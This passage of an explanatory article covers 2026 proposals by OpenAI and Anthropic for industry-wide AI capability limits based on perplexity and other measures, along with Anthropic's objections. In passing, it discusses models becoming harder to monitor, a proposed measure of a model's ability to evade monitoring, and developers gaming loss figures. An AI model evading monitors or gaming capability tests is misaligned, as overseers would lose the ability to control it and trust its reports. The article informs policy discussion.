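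This fails when executives believe the next year will decide who wins the market, because they then care little about later losses. It also fails when cheating is hard to detect. Anyone can test whether a public model answers questions about weapons, but competitors can't see what a company is training. Anthropic's new policy has the same difficulty, because its promise to match careful competitors takes effect only when there is strong evidence about what all of them are doing.

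### OpenAI proposes a common limit

The idea of shared limits spread during 2026. Constantin mentions a July appeal involving 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other companies, and in September Amodei called for developers to slow down together, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). In October Sam Altman explained to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get all the developers to agree.

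An agreement needs a measure of how capable each model is. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually came next had the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

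loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that predicts better has a lower loss. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data.

On that test GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, meaning it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%. Models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a typical probability of 47%, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability is around 50%. He does not know what they will be, and he expects models to become harder to monitor at the same time.

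Pachocki therefore wants developers to commit to a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Developers would also agree on common tests and, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), check each other's safety claims.

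Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which developers could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They argued that without shared rules, careful companies would fall behind, the same reason Anthropic had given for dropping its promise to pause.

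OpenAI made a small sacrifice by publishing its scores, because competitors can now see its progress more clearly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for doing so "at a real cost to itself". He quotes a commentator from METR who thought perplexity was a better basis for pacing than computing power, since much of the progress comes from using that power more efficiently. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, later gave this point some support. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each to train, often far fewer.

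### Anthropic's objections

On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution" but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, a limit on loss misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the initial training to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains.

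Second, a developer could easily cheat by changing its training so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

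The companies' numbers aren't directly comparable either, because each tests its models on its own code. Another problem, which Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, is that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. A limit of 0.76 would stop only the second company.

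Developers could easily fix this last problem by dividing the total by the number of characters instead. Testing every model on the same text would deal with the difference in code, as long as no developer trained on that text. Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is much more serious, because pretraining loss can't measure what a model learns later, whatever text is used. Pachocki had allowed for "other measurements" but did not specify which.

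Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also raised the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. These additions would make a limit harder to evade, but the companies would have more to negotiate. They would also need to agree on what counts as evading a monitor, which is harder to define than predicting text.

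### What staff contributed, and what nobody has agreed

Executives wrote these proposals, and both Pachocki and Kaplan run research that makes models more capable, but safety staff had done much of the groundwork. Employees had publicly asked for coordinated pacing months before Altman and Brockman's essay, and any limit that depends on monitoring will rely on tools and tests that safety researchers build.

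OpenAI dismissed one of those researchers, Mikita Balesni, about two months before Altman and Brockman wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Balesni had been seeking agreement among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. That is part of what OpenAI now wants, so his dismissal is hard to reconcile with its proposal, whatever the company's reasons.

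By early December no developer had agreed to a limit. Altman and Brockman had not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. In the two-company game, those details make it safe for a company to keep a safeguard. A third company outside the agreement could also take customers from both, and Chinese developers were only months behind.

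The companies have so far given up some secrecy for the proposals, but no sales, and none has stopped a model at a shared limit. They are still training stronger models. OpenAI's published curve ends with an unreleased model from November, and Anthropic's includes three unreleased models, the latest of which scores well above Claude Fable 5.2. If negotiations take many months, the companies may train models beyond the first limit before they agree on it.
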